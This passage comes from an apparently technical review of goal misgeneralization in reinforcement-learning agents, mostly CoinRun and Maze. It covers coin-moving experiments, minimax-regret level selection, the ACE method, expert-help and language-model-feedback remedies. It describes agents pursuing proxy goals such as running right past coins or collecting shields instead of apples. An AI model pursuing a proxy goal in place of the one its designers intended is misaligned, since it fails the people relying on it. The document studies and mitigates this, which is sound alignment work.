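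The agent gets its corrective training signal at the end wall, where there is no coin. In the videos published with *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained only with coins at the end keeps playing there until time runs out, so the episode lasts about ten times as long as a normal one. At α = 2%, an agent that ignores the coin would miss it in only 0.82% of episodes but would spend about 7% of its training steps at a wall with no coin.

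Standard training has practically no such steps. When training includes them, the critic has to learn that a wall with a coin is worth almost 10 and a wall without one is worth much less, so it needs to detect coins. The agent also has around 900 steps to move about at random. If it wanders back and touches the coin, the reward is far above the critic's lowered prediction, and PPO strongly reinforces the moves that led there. Reaching the coin this way is easiest in short levels, where the coin may still be on screen.

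### Why more training could help

Elliott and colleagues offer another way to think about small losses. Their idealized learner favors policies with a low F, where F = nG + λ log n. Moving some coins makes the average shortfall in reward, G, higher for the policy that ignores the coin, whereas before it was equal for the two goals. The nG term grows in proportion to the number of episodes, n, while the complexity term, λ log n, grows much more slowly, so even a tiny shortfall eventually outweighs any difference in complexity.

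As a rough example, if the coin is worth 1 point, the shortfall at α = 2% is 0.0082. Suppose λ is 200 higher for seeking the coin than for running right, close to the difference between corner-seeking and cheese-seeking mice in the grid experiment. The coin-seeking policy then overtakes the run-right policy after about 300,000 episodes at α = 2%, but only after nearly 8 million at α = 0.1%. CoinRun training has about 2 million episodes, so in this example moving 2% of the coins is enough and moving 0.1% is not. The exact numbers mean little, since nobody has measured λ in CoinRun and PPO isn't the idealized learner, but they show how the share of coins that must be moved could depend on the length of training.

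### How far does the coin have to move?

Langosco and colleagues moved only a few coins, to places anywhere in the level. In one condition of the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, most coins were moved a short way, to 80% or 90% of the level's length, and the rest were left at the end. Agents trained on these levels went for coins anywhere in the test levels, even though no coin in training had been in the first four-fifths of a level.

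Two thirds of the coins were away from the end, so the reward pressure was much stronger than at α = 2%. With the same accidental pick-up rate, an agent that ignored the coin would lose up to 2.7 points per episode, about 33 times as much. The true rate may be different for these coins, which the program dropped onto solid ground. Unlike the agents of Langosco and colleagues, these agents had a memory and learned with a different training method, V-MPO. The researchers trained ten agents per condition, kept the version of each that scored best during training, and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

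In the same experiment, they took agents trained only on standard levels and tested them with the coin visible and then with it invisible. The average rewards were nearly identical, which is good evidence that these agents got moved coins by luck and weren't even slightly attracted to them. Unlike the comparison with a script by Armstrong and colleagues, this one isn't affected by differences in skill.

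It is less certain that the agents from the 80–100% condition seek coins in general. The character starts at the left in all of these levels, so the coin is always to its right. An agent that goes right until a coin appears, then goes to it, would earn full reward in both training and testing. Placing a coin to the left of the starting point would show whether the agents had learned anything broader.

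### Why the corner proxy survived in mazes

The Maze game gives a less encouraging result. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner of the maze, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. Training with a larger region made the mouse better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze. But to the researchers' surprise, the mouse kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the exact corner was by then a poor predictor of where the cheese was.

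In both games, the reward was always in one part of the level during training. CoinRun agents generalized from the last fifth of the level to all of it, but the mice didn't generalize nearly as well from a small region. This may be because of what the agents can see. CoinRun's picture is centered on the character, so a coin a third of the way along looks much like a coin near the end. The agent has few clues about how far it has come until the wall appears, so it's difficult for it to learn to seek coins only near the end. Maze's picture shows the whole maze, so the mouse can easily tell where the top right corner is.

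The two games also require different kinds of detour. A CoinRun agent that keeps going right will pass every coin, and it only has to adjust its route when one comes on screen. A mouse may have to choose the correct path at the start. If the cheese is always in the top right region during training, the mouse can go there first and then look for the cheese, and this never takes it far out of its way.

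The different training methods could also explain part of the gap, as could the memory that only one group of agents had. A fairer comparison would be to train CoinRun agents with the full level visible and the coin always in the last fifth. If they then ignored coins near the start, the likely explanation would be what the agents can see.

### When can a proxy survive?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, has the most detailed theory of rare counterexamples. It divides levels into two kinds:

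- In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended objective.
- In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible reward by more than some amount C.

Standard CoinRun levels don't distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end, because an agent can't reach the end without getting the coin. A level with a moved coin is distinguishing if a best route to the end misses the coin. If the coin blocks the only corridor, every route to the end touches it, and the level provides no reward signal against the proxy. The share of distinguishing levels can therefore be lower than the share of levels with moved coins.

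Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so the researchers assume only that it finds one whose average reward is within a training error, ε, of the best, on a scale where the maximum is 1. Their first theorem is that if the share of distinguishing levels in training, α, is no larger than ε, training could find a policy that pursues the proxy goal. If distinguishing levels make up a share β of the levels after training, this policy will fall short of the best possible reward by more than β × C.

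A policy that always does what is best for the proxy goal gets the full reward in non-distinguishing levels. In distinguishing levels it gets at least 0, and no policy can get more than 1, so it loses at most 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, and since α is no larger than ε, the policy counts as near-optimal.

An agent that succeeds in 98% of standard CoinRun levels has a training error of about 0.02, so a 2% share of moved coins (α = 2%) is at the theorem's limit. An agent that ignores the coin still picks some up by accident, which reduces its actual loss to 0.0082, well within that error. Its training performance could therefore look like that of a successful agent that makes occasional mistakes. The theorem shows only that training could end with such a policy, and doesn't model the inductive biases that determine how likely this is. In CoinRun, most failures disappeared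 at this share.

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a game in which agents kept pursuing a proxy despite evidence against it in training. An agent gets a point for each apple it collects and loses a point when a monster catches it. Shields destroy monsters but earn no points. One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In 200-step test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though they had been rewarded for apples and never for shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes saw more situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

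### Looking for the worst levels

Ignoring the coin reduces average reward only slightly because levels with a moved coin are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* therefore proposes an objective based on regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward on each level. Under minimax expected regret, an adversary (in practice, a program that selects levels) looks for the mix of levels where the current policy has the highest average regret. Training then aims to minimize this worst-case regret.

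In CoinRun, an agent that ignores the coin has a regret of 10 in any level where it misses a coin it could have reached. An ideal adversary would select only such levels, raising the average loss from 0.08 to 10. The average would reach 10 whether those levels made up 2% or 0.002% of the original supply.

The researchers prove in their second theorem that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average reward is within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels. The lowest possible worst-case regret is zero, because some policy plays every level perfectly, so this policy's worst-case regret is at most ε. Its regret on any mix can't exceed its worst-case regret, so that is at most ε too.

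This assumes that the policy can see the whole level. A CoinRun agent can't, and it may have to choose between an upper and a lower path before it knows which one leads to the coin. Some regret is then unavoidable, because no policy can be perfect in every level. The researchers prove a weaker guarantee for such games. It allows an extra loss equal to the unavoidable regret in the worst mix of levels minus the unavoidable regret in the mix the agent eventually faces. If this difference is large, the guarantee rules out very little.

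Regret also works better than selecting the levels with the lowest reward. When the researchers tried that in a maze game, the adversary mostly chose mazes where walls cut off the cheese. For most training mixes, these made up about 80% of the mazes it kept, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary game. An impossible maze has low reward but no regret, because no policy could do better. An adversary that measures regret correctly therefore won't favor it.

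### Testing shares from 0.001% to 10%

The experiments used three games in which a mouse moves around a maze. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish are usually in the same place, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In Keys and Chests, keys are usually scarce, and the proxy goal is to collect them for their own sake. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents on levels that were nearly all distinguishing. They trained the agents with PPO, using a network much like the one in the CoinRun experiments.

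Ordinary training draws levels at random from the training mix. The researchers compared this with two methods that select levels by regret. PLR⊥ samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps a collection of 4,096 high-regret levels to train on. ACCEL also makes small random changes to levels it has trained on and keeps the results if their regret is high, so a single useful level can produce many similar ones.

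| Game | Share needed with random sampling | Result with regret-based selection |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | every version works at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | works at shares where random sampling fails |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | depends heavily on how well the program estimates regret |

The best results came from ACCEL with exact regrets, which the researchers calculated by solving each maze. Its agents learned the intended objective in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. With random sampling, 200 million training steps include roughly 1.6 million levels, so 0.001% is only about 16 distinguishing levels.

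Regret usually can't be calculated exactly, because most games have no program that can find the best possible score. The more realistic versions estimate that score from the highest score the agent has ever achieved in the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests. In levels with many keys and few chests, the agent rarely achieves a high score by chance, so the program underestimates the best possible score, and therefore the regret, in exactly the levels the agent most needs to train on.

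### Is 2% a special number?

With random sampling, two of the three maze games needed about 10% distinguishing levels, five times the share that made such a difference in CoinRun. The absolute number of examples doesn't explain this. A 1% share in Cheese in the Corner wasn't enough, even though it gives the agent about 16,000 distinguishing levels, about eight times the 2,000 moved-coin levels in CoinRun.

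The mouse may need more examples because finding its way to any point in a maze is harder than making a short detour to a coin. The training settings also differed. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high as in the maze games. Their bonus for random behavior was also ten times as high as in the two cheese games, which could have helped agents stumble on moved coins. But Keys and Chests used the same bonus as CoinRun and still needed about 10%.

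*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* varied how prominent the proxy is in Cheese on a Dish. The mouse receives the maze as a stack of grids, each showing where one kind of object is. In the main experiments, the cheese had one grid and the dish had six identical ones, which made the dish easier to learn about. When the dish also had only one grid, random sampling was fairly robust even at small shares. Adding more dish grids made random sampling much more likely to fail, while regret-based selection did about as well as before. The share an agent needs therefore depends on how easily the network picks up the proxy, and a CoinRun level with a more conspicuous end wall might need more than 2%.

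Longer training also helped, as Elliott and colleagues' formula would suggest, but only to a limited extent. At a share of 0.1% in Cheese on a Dish, agents with random sampling gradually stopped going for the dish after 200 million steps. At lower shares, they were still less reliable after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based agents were after 200 million.

Selecting levels can't help if none of them are distinguishing levels. When the share of these levels was zero, PLR⊥ never found one, and neither did ACCEL when its changes left the cheese where it was. ACCEL succeeded at a zero share only when the researchers let it move the cheese. The equivalent in CoinRun would be a program that can change the rule for placing the coin.

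## Can an agent learn to seek the coin without rewarded examples of moved coins?

Moving a few coins in training works because it creates rewarded levels where the coin isn't at the end (K ≠ L). Regret-based level selection needs such levels too. Designers may not have any, for example because they haven't noticed that the coin is always at the end of the level.

The causal diagram implies that reward alone can't make up for the lack of rewarded examples with moved coins. Suppose two designers train agents on standard CoinRun levels, and one rewards touching the coin while the other rewards reaching the end of the level. Since the coin is at the end of every level (K = L), both give the same reward at the same moments. A learning method that uses only the game and the reward will therefore give them the same kind of agent, and once the coin moves, at least one designer's agent will have the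 wrong goal.

A simple formula shows what is missing. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robotics paper, treats reward as a weighted sum of features. A CoinRun version would be

R = w₁ × (touches the coin) + w₂ × (reaches the end)

In standard levels, both features are 1 or both are 0, so the agent can learn only the sum w₁ + w₂ from the rewards. If the reward for success is 10, then weights of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 5 and 5 fit the rewards equally well.

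A remedy must therefore add either information about which goal is intended or a learning bias that happens to favor that goal. A bias towards coins would help a designer who wants the agent to seek the coin but hinder one who wants it to reach the end of the level.

| Remedy | What it adds | Tested on moved coins in CoinRun? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between candidate rewards | pictures of moved coins and one human choice | yes |
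| Asking an expert for help | moves by an agent that trained on rewarded moved coins | yes |
| Stating the goal in language | a description, plus knowledge of what the words mean | apparently not |
| Feedback from a language model | judgments about which runs are better | apparently not, but tested in Maze |
| Restricting what the network can use | the designer's knowledge of what matters | apparently not |

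### The ACE agent

Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent to seek moved coins without giving it the game's reward in any moved-coin level. Their method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), worked as follows:

1. The agent trained on standard levels with the usual reward. This provided examples of rewarded and unrewarded situations, each with two successive pictures to show movement and a gray bar whose shade indicated the agent's action.
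2. The agent explored 50 moved-coin levels, mostly by moving right, and saved the pictures from the first 50 time steps. It received no reward there.
3. ACE compared the new pictures with the earlier examples and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to going right and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person saw two pictures, each with a high score from one of the candidates, and chose the one that showed the intended goal.
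5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in moved-coin levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how step 3 works, but it relates ACE to published "diversification" methods. One of these, DivDis, trains a network with several outputs that must all fit the labeled examples, and penalizes the outputs for making related predictions about unlabeled examples. An output that detects the coin and one that detects the end of the level always agree in standard levels, but they can disagree on pictures of moved coins. This disagreement shows that there are two possible goals, but not which one the designer wants.

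In a test on 50,000 other moved-coin levels, the ACE agent got the coin 71.70% of the time, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent and 55.50% for the scripted policy. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as more than a fourfold improvement, because ACE beat the scripted policy by 16.20 percentage points and the standard agent beat it by only 3.63. The improvement is smaller when measured by missed coins, since the standard agent missed 40.87% and the ACE agent 28.30%, a reduction of about 31%.

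The agent may still miss some coins because it has had little practice, since 100,000 steps is only about 1,000 episodes of average length. Giving another agent the same extra training with the true reward could test this, but the paper reports no such comparison.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested a "prudent" agent that skipped the human choice and maximized the average of the two candidate rewards, much like weights of 5 and 5 in the formula above. It got the coin in 65.42% of levels. The coin designer and the end designer would both get the same agent, and it would serve each of them moderately well. Pursuing both rewards may explain why it got fewer coins than the full ACE agent, since it has to reach the wall before going back for the coin, which takes longer and gives it more chances to die.

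These results support what the diagram implies. The human choice supplies the one bit of information that the rewards lack. Armstrong and colleagues expect that the agent will eventually make this choice itself. Without further information, it would need a built-in preference to do so, such as one for objects over places. It would then choose wrongly for the designer who wants it to reach the end of the level.

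The evidence comes from the method's developers. Kahn (2023) reports in *Fortune* that Armstrong and his coauthor Rebecca Gorman founded Aligned AI, the company that developed ACE, and that a patent was pending. Armstrong told Kahn that the method made good progress even with half of the 50 examples, but those examples don't include the moved-coin levels used for further training in step 5. Kahn also writes that ACE tests which candidate better accounts for the new data. In the study, however, a person chose between the candidates, and the new pictures could not have determined the choice without rewards.

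### Asking people the right question

Recent robotics research tries to identify what a person still needs to clarify. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns a reward from human demonstrations. When the demonstrations don't determine how much some features matter, explanations prompt people to give extra demonstrations that cover those features. *Asking Smarter Questions* detects such features in a similar way and uses them to choose which pairs of behaviors to ask a person to compare.

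In CoinRun, a useful question would be whether the character should get a coin halfway through the level or reach the end without it. But both papers start from a list of features, and a CoinRun network receives only pixels, so something like step 3 of ACE would first have to identify the coin and the end as separate features.

Some human comparisons don't help an agent distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end of the level. Someone comparing two standard CoinRun runs will prefer the one that gets the coin, which is also the one that reaches the end. Chen and colleagues developed IMPEC, a method for choosing more informative comparisons. It picks the run whose place in a ranking would most reduce uncertainty about the reward, then uses human comparisons to find that place.

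IMPEC had the highest average score in five of six small grid-world tasks when tested against three other methods that used the same number of comparisons. In a task with lava, for example, it scored 17.65, against 8.70 for standard preference learning. The statistical evidence is fairly weak because each method had only five training runs. The methods differed mainly in how often the learned reward followed the wrong feature.

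Three of the tasks had misleading patterns that held in about 90% of training environments, so the other 10% could provide counterexamples. If the coin were at the end in every available run, even a perfect choice of comparisons wouldn't help.

### Asking an expert for help

In the experiment by Trinh and colleagues, an expert agent chose some of the standard agent's moves in moved-coin levels. The information about the coin came from the expert, which had trained with reward on such levels, so the method still needs rewarded examples. The standard agent didn't learn from the expert's help, so it would still run right without it.

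The difficulty is deciding when the agent should ask for help. Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of uncertainty based on the probabilities the agent gave to its possible actions. The agent did better with any of the five than it did without help, and the measures did not differ significantly. They then tried an anomaly detector, a program that learns what ordinary training pictures look like and flags unusual ones. It worked better on the agent's internal features than on the raw pictures, perhaps because a coin takes up very few pixels.

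Asking for help at random clearly outperformed the five uncertainty measures and did about as well as the anomaly detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that this is because random requests got the agent help earlier in the level, before it had passed the coin. For example, an agent that asks at random on 20% of steps and spends ten steps near a coin has an 89% chance of getting help at least once during those steps. With the uncertainty measures, the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after missing the coin.

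Better timing is possible, since controllers trained directly on moved-coin levels outperformed all of these methods and even the expert playing alone. But they too had learned from rewards for moved coins. Trinh and colleagues plotted performance against how often the agent asked for help, so there is no single success rate to compare with ACE's 71.70%.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 19 environments and 23 methods. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random again did surprisingly well. Controllers trained with access to the expert and the test levels did better in 15 of the 19 environments when their input included the raw picture than when it included only the first agent's internal features or action probabilities.

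CoinRun is one of the 19, but there the agent trains on easy levels and is tested on hard ones. The coin is at the right-hand end in both, so the result reflects the agent's skill and not which goal it learned.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* mentions asking an expert as an option when no level available before deployment distinguishes the goals. This can remove the need to find such levels in advance, but someone who knows the intended goal must still be available when they appear.

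### Stating the goal in language

The instruction "get the coin" specifies the intended goal, which a reward of 10 does not. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Starace (2023) tried in a master's thesis to bias agents towards the intended goal by describing tasks in natural language. The notes for the thesis's code, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, list a modified version of BabyAI, a grid world with language instructions. The demonstration videos show the tasks "go to the key" and "turn on the light bulb". There seems to be no CoinRun experiment.

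Adding the instruction "get the coin" to standard CoinRun training probably wouldn't be enough. It would be the same in every level, and going right would always satisfy it, so the agent could ignore the words or treat them as meaning "go right". The agent would need to learn what "coin" means from other tasks or from a model that already connects words with pictures. That knowledge would be the extra information that the agent needs according to the diagram.

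Even then, stating some goals explicitly may leave others ambiguous. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn et al., 2023) studied agents in a simple environment where instructions could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often couldn't explain an agent's choice. They suggest that subtle features of the environment may determine it.

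### Feedback from a language model

A language model could also judge an agent's behavior. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, using Maze with the cheese placed in a region at the top right during training. They trained an agent for 50 million steps with the ordinary reward, then showed GPT-4 Turbo 300 of its runs and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, the response noted that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.

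The researchers followed its suggestion to vary the location and recorded 158 runs with the cheese anywhere in the maze. GPT-4 Turbo compared 1,800 pairs of these runs, and a second network learned a reward function from its preferences. GPT-4 Turbo favored the run shown second in 56% of pairs, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

The agent then trained for another 25 million steps with the learned reward, but in the original mazes. For seven of the ten region sizes, it got more cheese in the test than an agent that had used the ordinary reward throughout. The gain was largest at size 4 and absent at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner.

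At size 1, which corresponds to standard CoinRun, the agent used the learned reward only in mazes where the cheese was in the corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner therefore earned the same reward, even though the reward had been learned from runs that separated the two. The larger regions already contained rewarded examples of cheese away from the exact corner, and the feedback may have made those examples more effective. The method therefore still seems to need some rewarded counterexamples.

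GPT-4 Turbo judged correctly whether a path reached the cheese in 77% of cases, where guessing would give 50%, and current models can presumably do much better. But a better judge wouldn't solve the problem at size 1, because CoinRun's ordinary reward already identifies the coin perfectly and the agent still learns to run past it. A learned reward can help only if the agent also trains in levels where the coin isn't at the end, as the ACE agent did in step 5.

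The same limit applies to rewards from vision-language models. *GoalLadder* (2025) describes earlier methods that use these models to score how well a picture of the environment matches a written task, with the score serving as the reward. It also notes that rewards learned from such models' preferences are still noisy. In standard CoinRun, even a noiseless score for "the character is touching the coin" would only duplicate the reward the agent already gets.

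### Restricting what the network can use

Designers could instead change the network so that the agent is more likely to learn the intended goal. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) takes this approach after finding that an agent can learn the wrong goal even in a game as simple as Pong. A concept bottleneck forces a network to base its decisions on concepts that people can understand, such as the positions of objects, so a designer can see which concepts the network uses and remove misleading ones.

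In CoinRun, the obvious concept to remove is the end wall. Removing it might make the critic rely on the coin, because the critic would need another cue that a reward is near. It would probably change the actor less, because the actor doesn't seem to rely on the wall. The actor needs to see the obstacles, and a designer can't remove those without making the game unplayable.
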